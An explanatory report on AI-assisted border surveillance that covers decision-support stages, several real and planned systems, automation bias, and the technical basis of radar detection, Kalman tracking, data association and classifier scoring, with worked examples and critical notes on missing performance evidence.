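# Military AI in border surveillance: threat classification, decision support and automation bias

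## How armed forces watch a border with automated sensors

Automated border surveillance is the use of radars, cameras, microphones and software to find people, vehicles and aircraft near a frontier and show a human operator which of them deserve attention. Armies and border police have used sensors for decades, but older equipment only gave operators a picture to interpret. Newer systems also label the objects in the picture, estimate which look dangerous and sort them into a list. Most of these are decision-support systems, which analyse data and advise a person, who makes the decision.

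Borders are hard to watch mainly because they are long. The European Union's frontier with Russia, Belarus and Ukraine runs for about 4,000 km, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Buzzkill*. South Korea guards its land border with the North, roughly 250 km long, with about 22,000 troops, according to UA.News' *South Korea plans to create border guard brigades*. At that density, the EU's eastern frontier would need about 350,000 troops. South Korea cannot maintain this many troops on its own border as its population shrinks, and its defence ministry wants to cut the number to 6,000 by 2040. Fixed surveillance equipment covers only 13% of the EU's external land borders, according to AlgorithmWatch's *BorderForce*, a study of the EU-funded surveillance project of that name.

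Most of what moves along a monitored border is harmless. Sensors pick up deer, cattle, birds, stray balloons, delivery vans, hikers, farm workers and other civilians who live and work on both sides, as well as the border guards themselves. The base rate, the share of observed objects that are threats, is therefore very low, and an operator may watch screens for a whole shift without seeing a threat. The BorderForce project's documents, which AlgorithmWatch obtained, describe manual monitoring as prone to fatigue and distraction.

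A real intruder can be ambiguous too. In September 2025, around 20 Russian military drones crossed into Poland. The European Council on Foreign Relations observes that the origin of such drones is clear but their purpose often is not, since Russia can claim, sometimes plausibly, that they strayed from the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones also stray across the same border. Surveillance systems use separate steps to identify an object, determine whose it is and judge its purpose.

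### From sensor return to human decision

The full sequence has seven stages.

1. Detection. A sensor picks up a signal that stands out from its background by more than some threshold. A low threshold produces many false alarms (alerts on harmless objects). A high one produces misses, which are real threats that trigger no alert.
2. Tracking and fusion. Software links successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is there.
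3. Classification. The system assigns the object to a type, such as bird, balloon, drone, person or vehicle.
4. Identification. The system or an operator decides whose the object is: friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. For aircraft the usual tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a cooperating aircraft answers with a code.
5. Threat evaluation. The system estimates whether the object intends harm and can do it, and ranks it against the others.
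6. Display. A screen shows the operator a symbol, a label, perhaps an image and a confidence score.
7. Human decision. A person ignores the object, keeps watching it, sends a patrol, jams it or shoots.

In practice, the listed steps overlap and sometimes repeat. Tracking starts before classification and continues until the object is gone, and the system may revise an earlier label when it gets a better camera image. Military writers also use "identify" loosely, sometimes to mean working out what an object is and sometimes to mean establishing whose it is. The distinction matters because a correctly classified drone may belong to one's own side.

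An invented case shows how the stages depend on each other. At two in the morning, a radar beside a border river registers a weak return 6 km out and 150 m up. The next few sweeps give returns along the same line, so the software opens a track for one object moving at about 20 metres a second and due to arrive in five minutes. A thermal camera turns to the position and detects a warm speck, which the classifier scores as 70% drone, 25% bird and 5% balloon. An IFF query gets no reply, but this is little help because a smuggler's drone, a hobbyist's drone and a goose would all stay silent, so the identity remains "unknown". Because the track points at a fuel depot, the threat-evaluation software still moves it to the top of a list of nine. The operator sees only a red symbol with the words "drone, priority 1" and has about three minutes to act.

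Suppose the object was a goose following the river, where the depot stands. The ranking software worked as designed, because a drone on that course would belong at the top of the list. The mistake came two stages earlier, when the classifier labelled the object a drone with a probability of only 70%. The 25% probability that it was a bird was lost somewhere between the classifier and the screen. An operator with the time and the habit of checking could still notice that it might be a bird by looking at the thermal image.

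### Four systems, in use and in preparation

Public descriptions of real systems rarely cover all seven stages, and they come mostly from the organisations that buy or sell the equipment.

The US Army uses sensors on the country's southern border, where a military task force supports the civilian border agency, US Customs and Border Protection. One is the Ground-Based Operational Surveillance System (Expeditionary), or G-BOSS(E), a self-contained set of cameras and other sensors. Military police and a Border Patrol agent used it at Wellton, Arizona, in April 2025. *CPE-IEW&S Systems Bolster Southern Border Security* (Edwards, 2025) reports that it can "detect, classify, identify, track and report on contacts" and that it fuses video and sensor data on a single display. A separate software framework, the Integrated Sensor Architecture, lets operators merge data from aircraft, ground sensors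 and fixed sites.

That official description comes from the Army programme office responsible for the equipment. It does not specify how much of the classifying is done by the software and how much by a soldier watching the video. The listed functions do not include threat evaluation. Edwards quotes a sergeant who says the system frees his unit from the limits of daylight and line of sight, but Edwards gives no rate of false alarms or misses.

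In May 2026, data scientists from the Army's Information Systems Engineering Command began a second project for the same task force. They are building a model that forecasts where on the border detections will occur, so that commanders can send mobile radars and reaction forces there in advance. According to *Advancing the frontline* (Mills, 2026), the task force wanted the model because it had been planning from week-old data. The model is a regression, a statistical formula that predicts a quantity from other variables, and it runs inside Maven, the US military's data-analysis platform. It does not label individual objects, and it was still in development in June 2026.

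Mills gives the team's accuracy target as "three to five standard deviations", but a standard deviation measures spread, not how often a forecast comes true. The model is also trained on detections rather than crossings, and detections depend on where the sensors are. If commanders move radars to the places the model identifies, those places will probably yield more detections, and the new data may appear to confirm the forecast even if no more people crossed there. Mills says analysts examine anomalies by hand and clean the data every week, but neither practice would by itself remove this effect.

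NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) is a plan for war, and much of it is still to be built. Its lead developer, the US Army planner Lt. Col. Sam Rosenberg, says in *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026) that it is meant to stop Russia from seizing part of allied territory before the alliance can react. He envisages a mainly uncrewed strip with three layers. In the detection zone, infrared, optical and acoustic sensors would watch for movement. In the disruption zone, cheap drones would attack whatever the sensors had found, and in the destruction zone, longer-range weapons would attack what remained. A shared data network would let one country detect an intruder and another engage it. TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* gives the length as 3,500 km and reports that human operators will make the final decision on strikes.

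The Next Web's *NATO is building an AI ‘Kill Web’ to stop a Russian attack* describes the intended sequence. A drone spots an armoured column, the system checks the sighting against satellite images, radar and ground sensors, and a commander picks the weapon. The allies' trials so far have been more modest. At an event in Wiesbaden in June 2026, engineers passed Lithuanian radar data to Finnish equipment of the kind platoon leaders would carry (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Later, in Romania, a team of five connected three different sensors to the national control centre in about four days, according to myportal.gr's *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα*, a Greek summary of a Defense News report. The target for a first working counter-drone capability is 2027, according to Adamowski's *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*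 (2026).

These trials test whether data can pass between national systems, which is a real obstacle. *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe talk the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (Watkins, 2026) reports a complaint from Maj. Ben Johnston, a British officer on the project, that technical standards differ from nation to nation. But a network that can send a label from Lithuania to Finland in seconds will send wrong labels as fast as correct ones, and the published accounts of the trials do not measure how often the labels are right.

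The public evidence on Frontier, a product of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems, is a sales page. *Redefining Border Security* claims that the software detects, classifies and assesses threats on its own while filtering out false alarms, needs no retraining for new cameras, and learns the terrain and routines of a particular sector by itself. Elbit offers no test results for any of this. A system that has learned a sector's routines could ignore a shepherd who passes every morning, but it could also ignore a smuggler who passes at the same time, and it might raise alarms throughout harvest, when the routine changes for innocent reasons. A buyer would want trial figures for both situations.

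South Korea has the longest record with these systems, and part of it is discouraging. Its arms-procurement agency, the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), finished installing new thermal cameras for the 22nd Infantry Division and some coastal units in December 2024. According to Daum's *South Korean military to integrate AI in frontline surveillance*, DAPA says that AI image analysis lets the system tell people from wildlife and that the cameras have reduced weaknesses due to false alarms and ageing equipment. DAPA published no rates with these statements. It had earlier declined to give the defence publisher Janes more information about the cameras, according to Janes' *South Korea to install enhanced border surveillance systems*.

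The defence ministry gave similar assurances about an earlier generation of equipment on the same border, promoting it as a way to guard the border with fewer troops. Yang reports in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* that every bidder had failed the acceptance tests and that the military had then relaxed the requirements. Yang also counts 2,749 malfunctions and errors over about five years from September 2015, or 1.5 a day. The count covers faults of every kind, so it does not show how often the system mistook a deer for a soldier, but it is a reason to ask for performance figures before the troops leave. The present plan is somewhat cautious. Hwang (2026) reports in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* that two divisions will set up specialised border-guard groups in October 2027 and that the Army will assess them before it forms larger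 units.

### Advice, weapons and two kinds of border

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. A decision-support system may use the same radar, tracking software and classifier, but after displaying the results it waits for a person to decide what to do. Engineers say a system has a "human in the loop" when a person must approve each consequential action.

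The difference is so small in engineering terms that a change of settings or policy can erase it. EFDI is an example. Maj. Ben Schiff, who manages its data network, told reporters that "the humans are deciding what the drone does", even if nobody steers it. In an interview for *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’* (Ruitenberg, 2026), Brig. Gen. Chris Gent of NATO's Allied Land Command described sensors that would "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries" (effectors are weapons and jammers). He said a hurdle is that NATO members differ in how far they permit autonomous sensors to fire. The two statements are compatible if a person approves every shot. Still, Gent's remark suggests that the human decision depends more on national permissions, which governments can change, than on the network's design.

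The law on using force differs between armed conflict and border policing. In armed conflict, a soldier may attack an enemy combatant who poses no immediate danger. In border policing, the people on the screen are civilians, who may be smugglers, asylum seekers or local farmers, and officers may use lethal force only as a last resort against a threat to life. US troops on the southern border work in the policing setting, within what the Army calls "narrowly defined authorities", and BorderForce will too. One BorderForce design document calls for "a decision-support system, not a fully autonomous decision maker" and requires an officer to review any alert before the authorities refuse someone entry.

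The consequences of error differ accordingly. A false alarm in the Arizona desert may send a patrol on an hour's needless drive or frighten a hiker, while one on NATO's eastern flank in wartime could lead forces to waste a missile or shoot down a friendly aircraft. Many borders fall between these extremes. Latvia is at peace, but its commanders must still decide whether to shoot at a drone that may have strayed off course, and consider where the wreckage would fall.

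### Following the machine and overruling it

In all these arrangements the safeguard is a person, and people misjudge machines in two opposite ways.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on the system's wrong output. For example, the operator by the river jams or fires because the label reads "drone", although the thermal image shows beating wings. Automation bias can also lead to an omission error, which is failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a man wades across in cold rain and the system misses him because his heat signature is below the detection threshold. The operator could have seen him on the ordinary video feed but has stopped watching it.

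Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. For example, an operator who has had ten false alerts from geese in a week might dismiss an eleventh alert triggered by a drone. If a supervisor responds to the false alerts by telling the crew to trust the software less, the crew may make fewer commission errors, which come from following wrong advice, but reject correct advice more often.

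## Combining radar and other sensors into one track

A surveillance radar sends out pulses and measures the energy that comes back from each cell, a small patch of range and direction. It measures some energy in every cell, because trees, rain and waves reflect the pulses (these unwanted echoes are called clutter) and the receiver adds electronic noise. The software first has to decide which cells contain an object.

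### The detection threshold

The software compares the energy in each cell with the detection threshold. The table shows the effect of lowering that threshold in a simple textbook model. In the model, the background is random noise, the object's echo fluctuates but averages ten times the mean noise, and the radar examines 100,000 cells per sweep. The software opens a track once it detects the object in at least three of five sweeps.

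| Threshold, as a multiple of mean noise | False detections per sweep | Chance of detecting the object in one sweep | Chance of a track within five sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | 0.1 | 29% | 14% |
| 6.9 | 100 | 53% | 56% |

Halving the threshold makes the software four times as likely to track the object but also produces a thousand times as many false detections. Small objects return weak echoes, so a unit that wants to find small drones has to use a low threshold and accept roughly that increase in false detections.

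The three-in-five rule discards most false detections, because random noise seldom appears three times in the same place. Clutter, such as a treetop that sways all night, often does appear that many times and so passes the rule. Sweeney, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* that false detections lasting several sweeps can start false tracks, because the threshold has to be low enough to detect weak targets.

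Constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection sets a separate threshold for each cell, because a single threshold for the whole picture would give few false alarms over calm water but many over woodland. In a widely used version, cell-averaging CFAR, the software averages the energy in N surrounding cells and multiplies the average by N(P^(−1/N) − 1), where P is the desired false-alarm probability. If P is 0.001 and N is large, the multiplier is about 6.9, as in the lower row of the table. The software leaves out the cells right next to the one under test, because a strong echo would spill into them and raise the threshold for its own detection.

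Setting the detection threshold from the average of the surrounding radar cells keeps the false-alarm rate constant, but not the chance of detecting a target. Blowing reeds raise the threshold, so the software may miss a drone that it would have detected over still water. Averaging also sets the wrong threshold where two kinds of terrain meet. Half the cells around a bush on a river bank are calm water, so the threshold is too low and the bush causes false alarms. Half the cells around a small boat just off the bank contain bushes, so the threshold is too high and the software may miss the boat.

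### NORAD's radar filters in February 2023

Radars also filter by speed. An object moving towards or away from the radar shifts the frequency of the echo, and the software can discard everything slower than a chosen limit. This removes balloons as well as most trees and many birds.

On 4 February 2023, a US fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches the continent's airspace, then changed its radar settings, and by 12 February US fighters had shot down three more objects, off Alaska, over the Yukon and over Lake Huron. NORAD's commander, Gen. Glen VanHerck, said at a press briefing that "velocity gates" filter out slow clutter and that NORAD had adjusted some of them to see smaller objects (Department of Defense, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023).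 An official said the next day that NORAD had changed the radars' gains (how much they amplify a signal) as well as the filters, according to a CNN transcript (2023).

NORAD had reasons for the old settings. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian major general, says in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm operators, so they filter out whatever does not fit the threats they expect. The drawback was that NORAD had missed earlier Chinese balloons. Washington Examiner's *Probing the gap* reports that VanHerck admitted this in the week of the first shoot-down and called it a "domain awareness gap".

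On 16 February, President Biden said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky. People were seeing more of them partly because of the radar changes. According to the Biden administration's *Remarks on the United States Response to Unidentified Aerial Objects* (2023), the intelligence agencies thought the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Two of them were still unidentified in 2026, according to TWZ's *We finally see the mysterious object shot down by F-16s*. If the agencies were right, the new settings worked as intended, since the radars found real objects that the old filters would probably have hidden. But a radar setting can select objects only by properties such as size and speed, and most small, slow objects are harmless. Officials did not say how many extra tracks the change produced, so it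 is unclear how much more work it created for operators.

This choice is harder for border units because a drone can hover, or fly across the radar's line of sight without getting nearer or farther, and a speed filter then discards it as a stationary object. Makers of counter-drone radars therefore set the speed limit very low. The Fortem TrueView R20, a commercial model, registers objects that approach or recede as slowly as 0.15 metres a second. It can therefore also register walking people and leaves in a breeze, which move about ten times as fast.

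### Predicting and updating a track

A detection gives a position at one moment. To join detections into a track, the software needs a model of how objects move. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an aeroplane that was in Shanghai an hour ago. It could now be anywhere in east Asia, but if it has been heading west, it is probably somewhere around Wuhan.

Most trackers use some form of the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that alternates between predicting where the object will be and correcting the prediction with a new measurement. The filter stores an estimate x, which holds position and velocity, and a matrix P, which describes how uncertain the estimate is. Each cycle has five calculations:

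- predicted state: x⁻ = Fx
- predicted uncertainty: P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q
- gain: K = P⁻Hᵀ(HP⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹
- corrected state: x = x⁻ + K(z − Hx⁻)
- corrected uncertainty: P = (I − KH)P⁻

F is the motion model, which usually assumes constant velocity. Q adds uncertainty for gusts and turns that the model leaves out. The new measurement is z, R is the sensor's uncertainty, and H converts the stored state into the quantity the sensor measures. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The gain K determines how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. It is close to 1 when the sensor is much more precise than the prediction and close to 0 when it is much less precise.

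Suppose a radar track puts an object 1,100 m from the border, approaching at 20 metres a second. The standard deviations, which measure the typical size of the error, are 10 m for position and 3 metres a second for speed. Five seconds later, the predicted distance is 1,000 m. The position error contributes a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 10² = 100, the speed error contributes (5 × 3)² = 225, and Q, which allows for unpredictable changes in the object's motion, contributes, say, 75. The total is 400, so the radar estimate now has a standard deviation of 20 m.

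### Fusing the radar with a camera

At that moment, a camera with a laser rangefinder measures the object's range as 1,030 m, with a standard deviation of 10 m. The gain is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8, so the fused estimate is 1,000 + 0.8 × 30 = 1,024 m. The new variance is 0.2 × 400 = 80, which gives a standard deviation of about 8.9 m. The fused estimate has a smaller calculated error than either sensor alone, and it is closer to the camera's measurement because the camera is more precise.

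This calculation is right only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose both sensors are on one mast, the software uses the mast's surveyed position to calculate distances from the border, and a survey error adds 15 m to both distances. The fused estimate should then have been 1,009 m, but the software still reports 1,024 m with a standard deviation of 8.9 m. If the object stays still and the sensors send 25 such pairs of measurements, the calculated standard deviation falls to 1.8 m, but the 15 m error remains. With an error in direction, the track's sideways displacement grows with distance. If a crew has aligned both sensors to a compass heading that is wrong by one degree, the track is 17 m too far to one side at 1 km and 105 m at 6 km. Because both sensors share the same error in each case, comparing their measurements does not reveal it. The crew needs an outside reference,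 such as a drone that logs its own position by satellite.

In *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection*, Dickerson, Kearney and colleagues (2025) flew a drone over a test field in North Carolina and tracked it with a Fortem radar and a network of radio receivers, which locate a transmitter from differences in the signal's arrival time. After the team removed implausible measurements and kept only the radar's longest continuous track, the radar had a mean error of 21.0 m but covered 77% of the flight. The receivers had a mean error of 25.8 m and covered 58%. A Kalman filter that fused the two covered the whole flight with a mean error of 21.9 m.

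So fusion filled the gaps without making the average position more accurate, as Dickerson and colleagues say. Results would probably be worse in the field. The test drone carried a transmitter that the receivers could detect, but only the radar could have tracked a drone that sends no radio signals. The team also estimated each sensor's uncertainty (the R in the equations) by comparing its measurements with the drone's satellite log, which nobody has for an intruder.

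### Deciding which return belongs to which track

The worked example had one object and one measurement. A real sweep may contain forty returns and a dozen tracks, and before the software can update any track, it has to work out which returns belong to which tracks, a step engineers call data association.

It begins with a gate, a region around the predicted position outside which the software ignores returns. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which is the difference between measurement and prediction scaled by the uncertainty of both. In the camera example its squared value is 30²/(400 + 100) = 1.8. A gate that admits 95% of genuine measurements of a single quantity has a limit of 3.84, so the camera's measurement passes. Because the calculation includes the track's uncertainty, the gate widens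 after a gap in the data (*Lightweight 3D LiDAR-Based UAV Tracking*, 2026). A wider gate makes it easier to find the object again but also lets in more returns from clutter and neighbouring objects.

Gates can also mislead engineers who check a filter. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) proves that measurements that pass a gate look more accurate than the sensor is, even in a perfectly set up filter, because the gate has removed the largest discrepancies. For a single quantity and a 95% gate, the variance of the remaining discrepancies is about 76% of the true figure. An engineer who estimates sensor error only from accepted measurements would therefore set R too low and make the filter overconfident.

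If several returns fall inside the gate, the simplest rule is nearest neighbour, which assigns the closest return to the track. A better variant, global nearest neighbour, considers all tracks together and picks the set of pairings with the smallest total distance, so that no return is assigned to two tracks. Both are fast, but they make a final choice at every sweep, and a wrong choice pulls the track towards the wrong object and makes the next wrong choice more likely.

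Joint probabilistic data association gives every possible pairing a probability, including the possibility that the sensor missed the object, and updates the track with the weighted average instead of choosing one pairing. *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) describes it as robust in moderate clutter and computationally efficient. Suppose the predicted distance is 1,000 m and there are two returns, one at 990 m with a probability of 0.5 and one at 1,020 m with a probability of 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that neither is the object. The average correction is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.3 × 20 = 1 m, so the estimate hardly moves and its uncertainty grows. This is sensible for one doubtful sweep, but if two drones fly side by side for a while, each track keeps averaging over both drones, and the two tracks can drift together into the empty space between them.

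Multiple-hypothesis tracking postpones deciding which return came from which object. The software keeps several complete histories of possible pairings and drops the unlikely ones as evidence arrives. If two drones separate after ten ambiguous sweeps, it can go back and choose the history that fits. However, two possible pairings at each sweep produce 1,024 histories after ten sweeps, so every practical version discards most of them early and may discard the right one.

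### What learned methods add

Neural networks now do parts of this work, such as replacing the detection threshold. Sweeney and colleagues trained a transformer, a type of neural network that weighs each part of an image against every other part, to find objects in simulated radar images of a rough sea. They fed its detections and those of a cell-averaging CFAR detector to the same conventional tracker, and tested echoes that averaged about two, three or six times the strength of the clutter. At the weakest level, the CFAR detector rarely found all three objects in the scene, while the transformer found them and the tracker followed them. The two detectors led to similar numbers of false tracks when the sea was empty and the tracker had no prior information about where objects might appear.

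The transformer took 0.66 seconds per image, compared with 0.27 for CFAR. Its test images came from the same kind of simulation as its training images, and the objects in them stayed well apart. A river with reeds, rain and a flock of ducks would be a harder test, but the published results do not include such a test on real radar data.

Neural networks can also help with data association. *Radar Tracker* (2025) compares learned features of an object's returns as well as its position, which helps when positions are inaccurate or several objects interact. In Liu and Dai's *Causal Neural Set Filtering for Online Multi-Target Tracking* (2026), networks score the possible pairings and also adjust the predicted motion and estimate the measurement uncertainty, but the correction step keeps the Kalman form.

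They compared trackers on 150 simulated scenes at three levels of difficulty, using a score called GOSPA that combines position errors, misses and false objects (lower is better). Their tracker averaged 0.88. This was 17% better than the best conventional method, PMBM (1.07), which also keeps several association hypotheses, and 19% better than an earlier learned tracker, Track-MT3 (1.09). It was also faster, taking 31 milliseconds per frame against 81 for PMBM and 117 for Track-MT3.

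The lead over Track-MT3 almost disappeared at the hardest level, which had the most clutter and the most missed detections. The scores were 1.65 and 1.68, and Liu and Dai's tracker did slightly worse on both missed and false objects. It stayed ahead because its positions were more accurate. A border unit would probably prefer fewer misses to more accurate positions, since a position error of a few metres matters less than a missed drone.

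The tracker relies on an older idea, the rule that each return should belong to only one object. When Liu and Dai removed this rule, the penalty for false objects at the hardest level rose from 0.25 to 1.33. They say the tracker's main limitation is that it compresses a long period of ambiguity into a single estimate, which is the problem that multiple-hypothesis tracking was designed to solve. Their multiple-hypothesis tracker scored only 1.59, but they had limited it to eight hypotheses. The published results for the new tracker, like those for the transformer detector, come only from simulation.

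### Track faults that the display hides

A track's symbol on the operator's screen looks the same whether the latest pairing was obvious or close to a 50-50 guess, which hides several faults.

Two tracks can swap objects. When a friendly drone and an unknown one cross paths, the software may pair each return with the wrong track. Both symbols continue smoothly, but because labels are attached to tracks, the unknown drone is now labelled "friendly" and the friendly one "unknown". The positions remain accurate, so a score such as GOSPA does not register the swap. Liu and Dai therefore also report a version that penalises changes of identity, on which their tracker scored 1.00, PMBM 1.18 and Track-MT3 1.44. People can make a similar mistake when they refer to tracks by number, as the crew of USS Vincennes did in 1988.

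If the radar and the camera have headings that differ by one degree, one object can appear as two. At 6 km, the two sensors place the object at points 105 m apart. If the gate is narrower than that, the camera's measurement falls outside it and the software opens a second track. The commander sees two intruders and may send two patrols. Widening the gate would prevent this, but it would also merge two drones flying close together into one track.

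One object can also become two tracks over time, as probably happened with the object shot down over Lake Huron. NORAD first detected a contact north of Montana on the afternoon of 11 February 2023. F-15s searched for it near dusk, in an area where they had no data link to the ground radars, but did not find it. The radar operators then lost it. Several hours later an intermittent contact appeared farther east and moved towards Wisconsin. VanHerck told reporters that the two were likely the same object but that NORAD had not confirmed it. The Department of Defense's news article the next day, *Efforts Underway to Recover Object Downed Over Lake Huron*, omits this uncertainty and describes a single object that entered over Montana and drifted east until a missile hit it. If the contacts were two objects, nobody ever accounted for the first.

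Stale data are harder to spot because the symbol keeps moving. When no return passes the gate, the filter skips the correction and continues on prediction alone, which engineers call coasting. This works for short gaps. In Dickerson and colleagues' test, the coasted positions had a mean error of 28 m, against 22 m for the updated ones. Coasting fails if the object turns. A drone that reverses course at 20 m/s just after the last detection will be 1,200 m from its symbol after 30 seconds.

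Designers can limit the damage from missed detections. *Lightweight 3D LiDAR-Based UAV Tracking* restarts a track from the next valid detection after a set number of misses. *Image-Domain Tilt Constrained Distributed Fusion for Maneuvering UAV Tracking* (2026) adds position uncertainty in proportion to how far the object could have moved since the last valid observation. Neither measure helps the operator much unless the screen also shows how long ago the last real detection was.

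A fusion system can also count the same report twice. Suppose a radar post sends its track to two national centres, and each passes it on to a third centre, which treats the copies as independent evidence. In the earlier example, counting the radar's 1,000 m twice and the camera's 1,030 m once moves the fused estimate from 1,024 m to 1,020 m and cuts its standard deviation from 8.9 m to 8.2 m, although no sensor has measured anything new. The commander may also think two countries have confirmed the track. Shared networks such as the one NATO plans for its eastern flank make it easy for copies to spread this way.

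A fusion filter can also count the same information more than once when it comes from a single sensor. Dickerson and colleagues suspect that the Fortem radar reports positions already smoothed by its own tracking filter, and that this filter sometimes stuck too closely to its predictions when the drone turned sharply. If so, each new position partly repeated the earlier ones, but the fusion filter treated all of them, about four a second, as independent measurements.

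The direct remedy is to tag every report with its original sensor and time, so that the receiving software can discard copies. Where tags are missing, engineers can use covariance intersection, a fusion formula that avoids overstating certainty even when nobody knows how much information two estimates share. The drawback of this caution is that, for two estimates of a single distance, the formula keeps only the more precise one. In the example, the result would be the camera's 1,030 m with a standard deviation of 10 m, and the radar would not improve it.

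## Working out what the object is

To classify a tracked object, the software compares its speed, echo, heat, shape and radio signals with those of known types.

### What each sensor contributes

Measuring speed and path requires no extra equipment, because the tracker has already calculated them. They are often enough to distinguish a walker from a truck, but they are weaker evidence for objects in the air. Birds and drones can both fly straight or circle, and balloons and kites resemble small drones in size, height and speed, as Tong, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer* (2026).

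Radar cross-section measures how strongly an object reflects radar, expressed as an area. A car's is usually several square metres or more and a small drone's is around a hundredth of a square metre, so radar cross-section helps to tell vehicles from drones. It is little help in telling drones from birds. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) cites experiments in which small drones and birds had similar values.

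Micro-Doppler is the extra frequency shifts that an object's moving parts add to its radar echo. Each shift equals 2v/λ, where v is the part's speed towards the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler* (Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, 2026) lists blades 12 cm long turning 70 to 85 times a second for the DJI Phantom 4, a common four-rotor drone. At 80 turns a second, the blade tips move at 2π × 0.12 × 80 = 60 metres a second. A radar with a 3 cm wavelength then measures shifts of up to 4,000 hertz above and below the shift from the drone's body. A bird beats its wings only 3 to 12 times a second, and a wing tip moving at 5 metres a second shifts the same radar's echo by about 330 hertz.

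In half a second, a radar records at least 80 drone rotor cycles but only about four bird wingbeats, according to *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar*. In that analysis, a classifier recognised birds about 95% of the time when the signal was 100 times as strong as the noise, and 99% of the time when it was about 300 times as strong. The classifier was much less accurate at sorting drones into three types, levelling off near 63%.

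Distance severely limits this method because echo strength falls with the fourth power of range. An echo 100 times as strong as the noise at 2 km is only about 6 times as strong at 4 km, which may be enough to maintain a track but is probably too weak to label the object reliably. Tong and colleagues add that micro-Doppler needs a high radar frequency and a long look at each object, which low-cost surveillance radars often cannot provide. A gliding bird also produces no wingbeats to measure.

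On the ground, the moving parts are limbs. A walking person swings two arms and two legs, while an animal on four legs produces a different rhythm. In *Micro-Doppler Classification of Humans and Animals Using FMCW Radar*, Manga (2025) recorded people, dogs, horses and cows to help catch poachers, a task close to border surveillance. In *Pedestrian and Animal Recognition Using Doppler Radar Signature and Deep Learning*, Buchman, Drozdov and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on the same kind of signal. A crawling person moves their limbs less, so they are likely to be harder to recognise.

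A thermal camera measures differences in heat, so it works in the dark, but it needs enough pixels across an object to show its shape. If a camera 640 pixels wide covers a 10-degree field of view, each pixel spans 27 cm at a distance of 1 km. A 30 cm drone fills about one pixel. To get eight pixels across the drone at that distance, the camera has to zoom in to a field of about 1.4 degrees, which is so narrow that the camera has to be aimed using the radar.

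Many drones also exchange control and video signals with a pilot. A receiver can compare these with the signals of known models. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) notes that this method is passive, so the receiver doesn't need to transmit, and that it depends less on light or visibility. Birds and balloons seldom transmit, so a video signal from the track's position is strong evidence of a drone. But a drone can also follow a stored route or receive commands through an optical fibre, so radio silence is only weak evidence that the object is something else.

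### From measurements to class scores

A neural network takes these measurements as a grid or list of numbers. *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive* (Karahan and Şanlıöz, 2026) uses a network called ResNet18 to sort spectrograms, which are pictures of how an echo's frequencies change over time. The network's layers apply filters to an image of 224 by 224 pixels and reduce it to 512 numbers that summarise its patterns. For each class, the last layer multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds the results to give a raw score.

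The softmax formula converts raw scores into percentages. It calculates e to the power of each class's raw score, then divides each result by the total for all classes. In the invented case, the goose by the river has raw scores of 2.64 for drone, 1.61 for bird and 0 for balloon. The formula turns these into about 14, 5 and 1, then into 70%, 25% and 5%.

The percentages add up to 100 whatever the object is, and they depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of −7.36, −8.39 and −10 also produce 70%, 25% and 5%, so the operator sees the same "70% drone", even though such low scores may mean that the object resembles none of the three classes.

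During training, the network processes thousands of labelled examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the score for the correct class. It is 0.36 when p is 0.7 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Because the penalty keeps falling as p approaches 1, training continues to raise p even after the correct class has the highest score. This is one reason networks tend to be overconfident.

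### Combining sensors when a class is missing

To combine radar and camera measurements, the software can start with the prior probability of each class, which is how common that class is in the airspace, and multiply it by the likelihood of each measurement. The likelihood is the probability of getting that measurement if the object belongs to the class. For example, if the camera shows no wingbeat, the likelihood for the bird class is the probability that the camera would show no wingbeat if the object were a bird.

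| | Bird | Balloon | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Radar likelihood | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Camera likelihood | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product of the three | 0.021 | 0.135 | 0.027 |
| Share of the total | 11% | 74% | 15% |
| Share if the list has no "balloon" | 44% | n/a | 56% |

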